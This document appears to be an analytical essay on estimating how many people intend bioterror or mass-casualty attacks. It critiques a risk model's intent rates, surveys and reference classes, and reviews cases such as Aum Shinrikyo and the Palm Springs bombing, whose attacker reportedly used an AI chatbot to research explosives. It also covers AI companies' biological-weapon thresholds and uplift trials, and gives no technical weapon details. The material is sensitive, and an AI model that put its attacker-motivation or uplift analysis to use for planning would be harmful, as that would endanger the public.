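| Step | Low | High |
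|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 15 to 64 | 210 million | 210 million |
| Share with a belief of the relevant kind | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Share of those who hold an extreme version | 2% | 8% |
| Adjustment because these beliefs are unusually extreme | × 1 | × 4 |
| Share of extremists who act violently each year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of those acts that aim at an epidemic | 10% | 50% |

Setting every step to its low value gives 0.00035 attempts a year in the United States, and setting every step to its high value gives 28, which is 80,000 times as many. Righetti ran a simulation that drew each step's value independently, so a high value in one step was usually combined with a middling value in another. This gave a narrower 90 percent range of 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year. The range would be wider if the errors were correlated, as they might be if one mistaken idea about extremists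 had influenced the estimates for several steps.

The median was 0.1 attempts a year, or about 0.0005 per million person-years. The mean was 0.46, nearly five times as high, because a few simulated worlds had very many attempts. Calculating expected harm requires the mean, which depends most on the values we know least about.

The last row of the table is not based on any data, and Righetti calls it highly uncertain. Righetti treats the whole result as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies, and some attackers have no ideology or adopt one afterward to explain what they already wanted to do.

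### Borrowing a rate from other violence

A reference class is a set of better-recorded events that stands in for a rarer one. The closest for Righetti's purpose is past attempts to get CBRN weapons, which gave the 0.01 per million person-years discussed in the previous section. There are very few such cases, so Righetti also turned to more common kinds of violence:

| Kind of violence | Rate per million person-years |
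|---|---|
| Airline pilots who try to crash their aircraft deliberately (per million pilots) | 0.3 |
| Serial killers, United States, 1980s | 0.3 |
| Serial killers, United States, early 2010s | 0.05 |
| Mass shootings, United States, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
| Mass shootings in public places only | 0.015 |

The analyst must then judge whether trying to cause an epidemic is rarer than each of these, and by how much. Righetti thinks it is probably at least ten times rarer than any of them, partly because a shooting or a crash needs much less than a month of preparation. But Righetti worries that the records miss many attempts, and so settles on the rate of known plots to assassinate an American president (32 since the Second World War).

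The main text gives that rate as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. This looks like a slip, because the adult American population accumulates 400 million person-years in little more than two years, and the plots are spread over nearly eighty years. Righetti's appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, which fits the underlying numbers. The higher figure would also make people who pursue an epidemic weapon more common than mass shooters, and Righetti believes the opposite.

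Even if the arithmetic is right, the estimate depends largely on the comparison chosen. A would-be assassin has one famous victim in mind and often wants to be famous, whereas someone engineering a virus must be willing to work alone for months and then kill any number of strangers. We have no good way to tell whether the second disposition is a tenth or a thousandth as common as the first.

### Asking experts

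The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey in which Williams and colleagues questioned 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to Righetti, who worked on the survey, respondents estimated what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, with a meaningful intention of killing more than 10,000 people.

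The central answer was about one in 100,000 for people with doctorates in "wet-lab" (hands-on laboratory) biology, and one in 10 million for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Righetti's model assumes 150,000 such doctorate-holders and 20 million such graduates, so these answers imply that three or four people start work each year. That would be perhaps 100 people over three decades, compared with the 13 on public record as having pursued biological agents other than toxins.

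Many answers were much higher. Righetti's upper bound from the survey is 100 per million for both groups, which would mean 2,000 STEM graduates a year. Two respondents gave a rate of one in 1,000, more than ten times the American homicide rate. Righetti suspects that some people misread the question. They may also have struggled with the scale, since it is easy to drop zeros when writing one in 10 million as 0.00001 percent.

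It is also unclear who counts as an expert on this question. The institute recruited from leading molecular biology laboratories, a synthetic-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an online critique of such surveys, describes this sample as far less biased than an earlier survey's, which was chosen from people already worried about human extinction. But knowing how to grow viruses, or how to regulate the people who do, doesn't make someone an expert on why a person would want to kill thousands of strangers.

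Researchers have been able to check similar forecasts about capability, and found large errors. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with access to AI models would complete all three, but only 5 percent did. Superforecasters predicted 16 percent, and virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off at 40 percent. Most respondents to the 2025 survey instead underestimated AI. They did not expect it to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

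Someone could run those tests and use the results to correct the forecasters. The intent questions were about 2026, which is nearly over, but nobody can score the answers.

### Choosing a value

Righetti gave the reference classes more weight than the survey and chose a rate for each of three groups. The last column applies each rate to the whole group:

| Group | Size | Chosen rate per million person-years | Range | People beginning each year |
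|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.045 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

The estimate uses a rate for biologists ten times that for other STEM graduates, on the reasoning that biologists are more likely to know that such a weapon is possible and to expect to succeed. Several people Righetti interviewed made this argument, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. The reasoning seems plausible, but one case is too little evidence to determine whether the multiple should be ten, two or fifty.

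Together, the three rates imply that about 80 people would begin work over thirty years, most of whom would have to be missing from the public record. That is possible, because a month of reading and shopping for equipment leaves little trace. Righetti applies the rates only to the much smaller number of people who could succeed. If people who could not succeed are less inclined to try, the total would be lower than 80. For STEM graduates alone, the chosen rate implies 18 people in thirty years, compared with the two events that Righetti took from the case histories.

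Righetti's appendix averages the estimates from recorded events with those from beliefs and gets one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. This is a thirtieth of the rate the main text uses for STEM graduates. The error over assassination plots may explain part of the difference, because it inflated one of the main text's estimates by a similar factor.

Each range in the table spans a factor of 100. With only two events to go on, chance alone accounts for a factor of 30. The range must also allow for unrecorded attempts and for cases that may be poor comparisons, so a factor of 100 is, if anything, rather narrow. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own ranges. The median superforecaster's range for STEM graduates was 0.01 to 1, about three times higher than Righetti's. That is close agreement for this subject, but it is not independent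 confirmation, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first.

### Whether there is a stable rate to find

A base rate is most useful when it is stable. The number of serial killers in the United States fell more than sixfold between the 1980s and the early 2010s, so an estimate made at the peak would have been far too high a generation later. Opinions can change faster. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, report that support for political violence in the United States, and personal willingness to engage in it, fell between 2022 and 2023.

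The intent rate may also rise when an attack looks more feasible, and almost all the evidence comes from decades when hardly anyone outside a specialist laboratory could have engineered a virus. So I think it is safer to treat Righetti's numbers as estimates of intent under past conditions than as a fixed rate.

Kempkey and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only whether AI or a conflict would push the attempt rate up or down, and they warn readers not to infer that the effect is large. This claim is easier to defend, but a government deciding how much to spend needs to know the size of the effect. A middle course is to estimate a ratio, such as a doubling, which does not require knowing whether the starting rate is 0.001 or 0.03. Whether the doubling meant one more person in a decade or several more every year would still depend on the starting rate.

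Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about intent less than uncertainty about other parts of the model, but thinks government agencies with private information may have more options. They know about plots that never became public, and the specialists who estimated more than 10 American ricin cases a year may have had such plots in mind. If an agency had records of 60 cases in thirty years, rather than the two in the public record, the 95 percent interval for the expected number would run from 46 to 77. The top of that interval is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with 30 times when only the two public cases are used.

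Files like these could also improve the estimate of how many people act. An agency that had investigated several thousand people for threats or extremist statements could check how many went on to prepare an attack, although its intervention would have stopped some of them. It would still have to decide which of the 60 wanted to cause an epidemic and which wanted to poison a spouse. Its files would also miss some of what the public record misses, including plans that people abandoned without telling anyone.

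## Why few people seek mass casualties, and who the exceptions are

David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. That is probably right about the general public, but it doesn't explain why people who have already taken up violence so rarely try to kill as many as they can.

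### What mass killing would cost a violent group

The best-known explanation is that most terrorist groups want attention for political ends, which mass killing would not help them achieve. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Some bombers of that period telephoned warnings to their potential victims. In a later report, Jenkins argued that killing large numbers of people with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would not serve the purposes of most terrorist groups (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

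*Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors* (Bale, Hynes and Reidy, 2019) defines terrorism as violence that the perpetrator hopes will influence an audience beyond the victim. Like the GTD's criteria, this tends to exclude people who want the deaths for their own sake, so Jenkins's claim becomes partly true by definition.

Groups also have to consider the people they claim to represent. Bale and colleagues describe extremist ideologies as promising those people a better world. A weapon that killed thousands in Belfast or Bilbao would have killed many of the people the IRA or the Basque group ETA claimed to fight for. Even al-Qaeda worried about losing support. In 2005 its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the leader of its Iraqi branch that the leader's slaughter of hostages and Shia civilians was reducing support for the movement among ordinary Muslims.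 A contagious disease would be even worse for such a group because it could spread to its own members and their families.

Most attackers also stick to methods they know. Peter Bergen, in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, compares Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group and shot and killed 49 people in Orlando, with Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher whose anthrax letters killed five. When al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not, according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network.

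Lack of education does not seem to explain why attackers prefer familiar methods. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, including those of September 11. All the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the attackers who went to university had studied science or technology. They still used bombs and hijacked aircraft. But some groups tried unconventional weapons and got poor results, so the preference for familiar methods may partly result from those failures.

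Jenkins eventually revised the claim. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), he wrote that many of today's terrorists want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. By then al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and a Saudi cleric had issued a religious ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against American civilians. After gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, Jenkins called the attack a strategic masterstroke for its planners (*Mumbai's Terrifying Logic*, 2008). So a political aim restrains the number of deaths only while the group believes that more deaths would hurt its cause.

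Policing also keeps attacks rare. *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (Hoffman, 2025) notes that the United States has suffered no second catastrophic attack but warns against attributing this to infallible security. It would be equally wrong to attribute it to a lack of willing attackers.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of an organization that wanted mass death and had the means to pursue it. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. He ran for the Japanese parliament with two dozen followers in 1990, and all of them lost. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that Asahara came to believe that Aum itself must bring on the apocalypse, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's most promising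 graduates.

Aum began with biological weapons. From 1990 its members repeatedly released what they believed were lethal agents, but nobody is known to have died. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, examined these efforts. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study drew on long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, and earlier writers had paid far less attention to the failed biological program than to the cult's chemical attacks.

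After these failures, the cult put more effort into chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands.

Aum kept going for five years partly because its money did not run out after a failed attempt, and because members who doubted the project faced a leader who claimed divine authority. A lone actor has neither a leader nor a staff, and one failure may use up all his savings. Aum's change of weapon also matters for threat models. The group cared more about the result than about using any particular weapon, so when it met obstacles in biology, it turned to chemistry.

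But the cult's two sarin attacks had narrower aims than bringing about the end of the world. In Matsumoto, the targets included judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult, and in Tokyo, its leaders hoped to disrupt an expected police raid. Even in an apocalyptic cult, only a small inner circle worked on killing people, and it used its weapons largely to protect the organization.

### People who want everyone dead

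Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" for action by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. They expect the motive for it to be more common among individuals than among groups. With eight billion people alive, they think a few will almost certainly come to see human extinction as the solution to their troubles because of delusions, personal trauma or an idiosyncratic belief system. A group would need an ideology that calls for such an outcome, because its members usually have to share the motive. People join ordinary militant groups out of love, family duty or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for those reasons.

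Three worldviews might lead people to seek mass casualties. Believers in "cathartic utopianism", such as Aum, want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists want to remove humans for the sake of other species. "Strong negative utilitarianism" holds that reducing suffering matters above all, which could imply that ending all human life would be kind.

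The evidence for these ideologies is mostly written statements. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto called humankind a "cancer", and a 1989 item in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Neither is known to have led to an attack. RISE, a group founded by two students in Chicago, went further and planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The founders had scaled the plan down to their own region by the time recruits informed on them in 1972.

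The philosopher Émile Torres compiled the fullest list of "omnicidal" people, those who want to kill all or nearly all of humanity, in *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena* (2018). Besides religious and environmental extremists, the list includes individuals with private hatreds, such as Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine High School shooters of 1999, who wrote that no one should survive. Although Harris wanted everyone dead, he planned an attack on his own school with weapons he could get, and he and a classmate killed 13 people there.

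A catalogue of this kind shows that omnicidal wishes exist, but not how common they are. Responding to a list of people who had expressed omnicidal urges, Knutsson pointed out that it would miss anyone who kept such urges quiet. It would also include people who wrote such things in anger and never meant them. Torres's later *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) also discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's "Agents of Doom", the powerful states and companies that create catastrophic risks without wanting a catastrophe. Torres thinks both groups deserve study.

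### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. It killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the attack an act of terrorism. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) lists 74 incidents, and this was the only one with an anti-natalist motive.

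Anti-natalists hold that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Most simply choose not to have children. Bartkus held a more extreme view, sometimes called pro-mortalism, which favors death as an end to suffering. In a recording that investigators attributed to him, he said he was angry that nobody had asked his consent before bringing him into the world. His views came close to strong negative utilitarianism. Two years earlier, Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no violent group or individual who explicitly adopted that position.

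Prosecutors later charged Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, with supplying material for the bomb. Park died in custody before a trial. According to the criminal complaint, Bartkus had also used an AI chat application to research explosives. If so, the chatbot may have given him some uplift, though he also had human help. Prosecutors did not allege that it gave him his beliefs or encouraged him to act on them. The case therefore shows that someone with an anti-life ideology used AI while preparing an attack, but it is not evidence that AI increased the number of such people.

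The attack meets START's threshold for a mass-casualty incident, but it was far smaller than the ideology would seem to require. Bartkus attacked a symbol of procreation on a day when the clinic had no patients, so he apparently cared about the message as well as the harm.

### Nihilistic violence and the official numbers

The FBI has a newer category, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people whose violence seems to lack an ordinary cause. In written testimony, FBI director Kash Patel says they act mainly out of hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos (*Statement of Kash Patel*, 2026). He still attributes political, social or religious goals to them. Zacharias Pieri, a researcher who spoke to PolitiFact, thinks they do not necessarily have any clear objective.

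On November 18, 2026, the FBI's deputy director told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of this kind, and the news agency IANS (2026) reported an increase of about 85 percent this year. Earlier figures were much lower. In May 2025, ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reported 250 investigations tied to one network, which blackmails children into harming themselves and others. NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) cites more than 350 investigations in December 2025 into 764 and other nihilistic groups.

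These numbers are not directly comparable. An 85 percent rise to 1,474 implies a starting point of about 800, more than twice the December figure, so the FBI was probably counting different things. The label is also used more broadly now. A review described by Just Security found more than two dozen arrests from earlier years that would now fit it. On a Lawfare podcast, the researcher Seamus Hughes attributed the growth in cases both to a real rise in such groups and to officials' reluctance to use the term "domestic terrorism".

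Being investigated is also very different from attempting mass murder. The FBI cautions that some members of these networks want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. Zoschak and Keneally counted 16 nihilistic plots and attacks in the United States in 2025, which killed six people, compared with 12 deaths in 2024. These attackers chose victims almost at random and hoped to do as much harm as possible, which makes them an exception to Jenkins's original claim. But many of those linked to 764 acted to impress its members or gain admission, so they too wanted an audience, though theirs was a chat group rather than a government.

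### Testing the apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the exceptions the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any given act, however immoral or self-defeating. If a technology made devastation cheap and easy, and nobody could police everyone, that fraction would be enough to cause it.

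The argument depends on the size of the fraction and on how many people have access. If a share p of people would use such a weapon, and N people chosen without regard to their motives can get it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The shares below are invented.

| People with access | If one in a billion would use it | If one in 10 million would use it |
|---|---|---|
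| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 8 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Bostrom does not need a precise estimate because both shares give nearly the same result when everyone has access. The results differ almost a hundredfold when only a million people do. Torres's earlier essay *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) makes a related point by comparing a world where nearly everyone has access to doomsday weapons with one where a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. Judged by technology alone, the second world is safer. But the first would be safer if everyone in it were peaceful and many people in the second wanted to kill everyone.

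Aum, RISE and Torres's catalogue are enough to show that such people exist. We can't infer from history what fraction of people they are. Nobody has ever had an easy and reliable way to destroy civilization, so we haven't seen how many people would decline to use one.

Airline pilots perhaps provide the closest small-scale test of how many people would choose human extinction if they could. They can kill more than a hundred people without acquiring a weapon or learning a new skill, and a very small number have done so. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot killed himself and 149 others. This suggests that screening for a trusted profession does not exclude everyone willing to kill on that scale. But a suicidal pilot needs only to disregard the passengers' lives, which is much more common than wanting humanity to end, so the rate among pilots is weak evidence of how many people would choose extinction.

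Kallenborn and Ackerman give one reason why the few people who do want mass casualties have done so little damage. Existential harm is much harder for one person to cause than for a group of at least several people, and someone who wants to kill everyone has to find others who agree. They conclude that the chance of terrorists causing existential harm is extremely low in the near to medium term. The need to find others would protect us less if a tool allowed one person to do the work of several.

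### Whether an easier weapon would create its own demand

People seldom plan what they think is impossible, so whether they intend to kill may depend on the means they believe they have. The discussion so far has instead treated the wish to kill as something that comes before any thought of means. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said that if there were a button he could press, he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if it meant that millions of people would die. He died in 2020 and is not known to have attacked anyone. He would not be counted in an intent rate, although his conditional wish might have become a plan if he had believed that one could work.

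Al-Qaeda provides the best evidence that a belief about feasibility can start work on mass-casualty weapons. Alan Cullison, a reporter who obtained one of the group's computers in Kabul, published some of its contents in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). In a 1999 message, Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to make. Al-Qaeda then began a small program. The group already wanted to kill Americans, but the warnings gave it a new ambition, even though the weapons were much harder to make than the message implied.

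Righetti builds a similar effect into the bioterrorism model. In the scenario where AI can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti assumes that the share who try in a year doubles among science graduates and the general public. It stays the same for laboratory biologists, perhaps because they already know what is possible. With the model's central values, removing the doubling would lower the estimated risk in that scenario by a little under half. The doubling is a judgment that no direct measurement supports, and could easily be too high or too low.

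The main objection is that most attackers would still choose something simpler. Transformer asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties with no special expertise, would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he had the chance. Zoschak and Keneally found that 69 percent of the 2025 incidents involved firearms. Someone who wants to kill 20 people at a particular place and be there when it happens gains little from a weapon that takes months to prepare and whose effects he cannot see. Even if preparing it became twice as easy, it would still be much harder than using a gun.

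Vehicle attacks also suggest that an easy method is not enough to make attacks common. Trucks were available for about a century before ramming attacks became a familiar form of terrorism in the 2010s. They became familiar because jihadist propaganda promoted the method and attackers saw it work, most lethally in Nice in 2016, where a driver killed 86 people. Bostrom similarly suggests that the residual will grow once a first attack has made the act culturally familiar. On this view, an easier weapon might go almost unused for years and then quickly attract imitators.

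Terrorists may not wait for others to go first in every field. Bergen quotes Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who describe them as "often capable adopters" of technology rather than pioneers. He also cites Antonia Juelich, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and found that it had used AI to plan attacks. None of that work involved weapons of mass destruction. The group used a new tool for the kind of violence it already practiced, which supports the objection more than it supports the idea that the group had new ambitions.

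The objection is convincing for people who want revenge, fame or a political concession, who make up most of the attackers on record. It is much weaker for the few who want more deaths than guns and trucks can cause, because they have no simpler substitute. Some of them may have done nothing so far because they saw no way to succeed. A modest change in what looks possible could matter a great deal for this group, and past attempts would be almost no help in predicting it.

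## How capability-based risk models treat the number of willing actors

Most tests of AI and biological weapons measure what people could do with a model's help. An evaluator gives people tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon and compares their results with and without AI, or gives the tasks to the model alone. The AI company sets a threshold in advance and adds safeguards if the results cross it.

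Predicting more attacks because more people could carry them out requires assuming that willing people already exist and that lack of skill holds them back. Companies usually leave this assumption unstated.

### What the company thresholds count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work with laboratory equipment and without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and says it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026)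 said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI associates the High threshold with the danger of a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with such weapons. The frequency of attacks depends on how many people try, but the threshold concerns only whether novices could succeed. A model could therefore cross the threshold without causing any attacks if no novice wanted to carry one out.

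The threshold also doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that it could mean 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Of the 20 million STEM graduates in the bioterrorism model, 0.01 percent is 2,000 people. At Righetti's central intent rate for graduates, one of those 2,000 would begin work about every 17,000 years. If an AI model enabled all 20 million, one would begin about every 20 months.

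Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

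In May 2026, Anthropic revised the higher threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to match the threat that concerned it more closely (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Both versions concern the skill that the model supplies. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes the company's 2024 policy, which did refer to numbers of people, but it warned of an increase in those who "could cause" catastrophic damage, not those who would want to.

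The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its threshold at help that would enable actors with low to medium resources to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is the closest of the three to the risk formula, since expected harm depends on how many people attempt attacks. The framework does not estimate that number.

These thresholds also leave out any effect a chatbot might have on whether someone wants to attack. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it is separate from its weapons threshold. A model that gave a would-be attacker a little help and a little encouragement could stay below both.

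### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the assumption about skill in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on tasks representing parts of a virology procedure, using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. About four novices with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the novices with AI did make modest gains in intermediate progress.

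So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Righetti's main scenario requires a 10-point improvement, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it, although that scenario involves science graduates attempting a complete procedure.

Newer models may do better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk, partly because current models can guide a user accurately through a full virology procedure. It also cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Physical work seems harder to improve than analysis on a screen, but a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence of what a novice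 could do with the models of late 2026.

Trials of this kind do not measure how many people want to carry out an attack, because the researchers recruit participants who agree to attempt the tasks. The result is a success rate among people who try. The participants do not have to hide their work, pay for it themselves or wish anyone harm.

People can also overestimate how much AI helps. Forecasters expected about five times as many of the novices with AI to finish as did. If would-be attackers are similarly optimistic, AI could lead more of them to begin even when it barely improves their chances. Most of these extra attempts would fail, but a model that inferred demand from measured uplift would not predict them.

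### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti's model is an attempt to work out what a positive result in such a trial would mean for the public. It multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"People" means those with a given level of education and enough money to buy equipment. Laboratory success is the share who could make a known virus under good conditions. Operational success is the share of those who could also do it in the real world, while obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The intent rate applies only to these capable people. If one of them releases a virus, Righetti estimates a 20 percent chance that it causes an epidemic, defined in the model as more than 10,000 deaths. Such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, a figure based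 mostly on natural outbreaks.

In the main scenario, AI passes two tests. It raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a virology procedure within three months by 10 percentage points, and it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti then changes the parameters as follows:

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
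| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent rate per million person-years | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Operational success stays the same even though AI helps with planning. Righetti reasons that the few novices who could make a virus unaided would be unusually able, and so good at the other steps too. With AI, less able people would also get that far, and their weaker performance on the other steps would roughly cancel out the help with planning.

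Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing parameter values from ranges. With AI, the median yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor rose from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and median expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Valuing each life at about $8.75 million, Righetti puts the cost of the additional deaths at roughly $100 billion a year. The 90 percent range for deaths with AI runs from about 1,000 to 305,000, so the average would be higher than the median.

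The number of people who could carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold. The risk grows more slowly because most of the newly capable people are STEM graduates or members of the general public, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try than biologists. Even a perfectly accurate count of capable people would therefore exaggerate the increase in risk.

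The six subject experts who reviewed the model expected a smaller change. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and their estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000.

### The doubled intent rate

Righetti lists which parameters each AI capability would affect. The entry for the intent rate is "n/a", with a note that one could consider AI making bioterrorism more salient. Persistence, which Righetti uses only to help estimate laboratory success, is also marked "n/a", with a note about AI increasing motivation. A reader of that list would conclude that the model leaves demand fixed.

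But the intent rates for STEM graduates and the general public both double in the AI scenario. Righetti explains in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they know AI greatly improves their chance of success, though the footnote mentions only the new figure for graduates. By the same logic, the rate for biologists should also rise, since their laboratory success doubles, but Righetti leaves it unchanged.

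Multiplying the central values in the table shows how much the doubling matters. The totals below are not Righetti's, and they depend on the meaning of operational success. Righetti's summary table labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but elsewhere Righetti treats it as the share who get through and argues that biologists would do better than others at this stage. The totals use the second meaning, because under the first, biologists would be the most likely to fail.

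Take the STEM graduates in the AI scenario. Of 20 million people, 11 percent could make a virus, and 33 percent of those could also overcome the practical obstacles, which leaves 726,000. At 0.06 per million, one of them would begin work about every 23 years. With a one-in-five chance of an epidemic each time, graduates account for a yearly risk of 0.87 percent. Adding the other two groups, and repeating the calculation with different assumptions, gives:

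| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.17% |
| Intent rates double, but abilities stay the same | 0.23% |
| Abilities rise, but intent rates stay the same | 0.8% |
| Both rise, as in Righetti's scenario | 1.4% |

The last figure is higher than Righetti's 1.0 percent partly because Righetti's more detailed tables put operational success for the two less trained groups at 26 percent instead of 33. With 26 percent, the chance is 1.1 percent if both rise and 0.7 percent if only abilities rise.

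Doubling the intent rates adds only 0.05 percentage points to the risk without AI, but almost 0.6 points once AI has raised people's abilities. Without AI, biologists account for 70 percent of the risk, so it makes little difference if twice as many other people try. With AI, the other groups account for more than 80 percent. A small effect of AI on how many people try could therefore become important as the technology improves, and an analyst who checked for it with older AI models might wrongly dismiss it.

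Righetti's own simulations show a similar interaction. Raising laboratory success among graduates to 10 percent, with everything else unchanged, leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their intent rate, to one per million, leaves it below 33,000. Doing both raises it above 100,000. Righetti warns that such interactions will be hard to measure and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate of total risk.

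It is also unclear why the intent rate should double rather than stay the same or rise tenfold. Laboratory success among graduates rises elevenfold in the scenario, so a doubling is a fairly weak response. If intent rose in proportion to laboratory success in all three groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be more than 6 percent. That seems too high to me, because most people's reasons for not committing mass murder have nothing to do with the odds of success. But the yearly chance ranges from 0.8 percent to more than 6 percent depending on this assumption, and nobody has data that would settle it.

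Righetti doesn't apply the footnote's reasoning consistently, either. In a second scenario, AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses, which raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Righetti keeps the intent rates the same as in the first scenario. If better odds attract people, the higher chance of an epidemic should attract a few more, though the larger number of deaths might put some off.

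### Whether capable people are less willing

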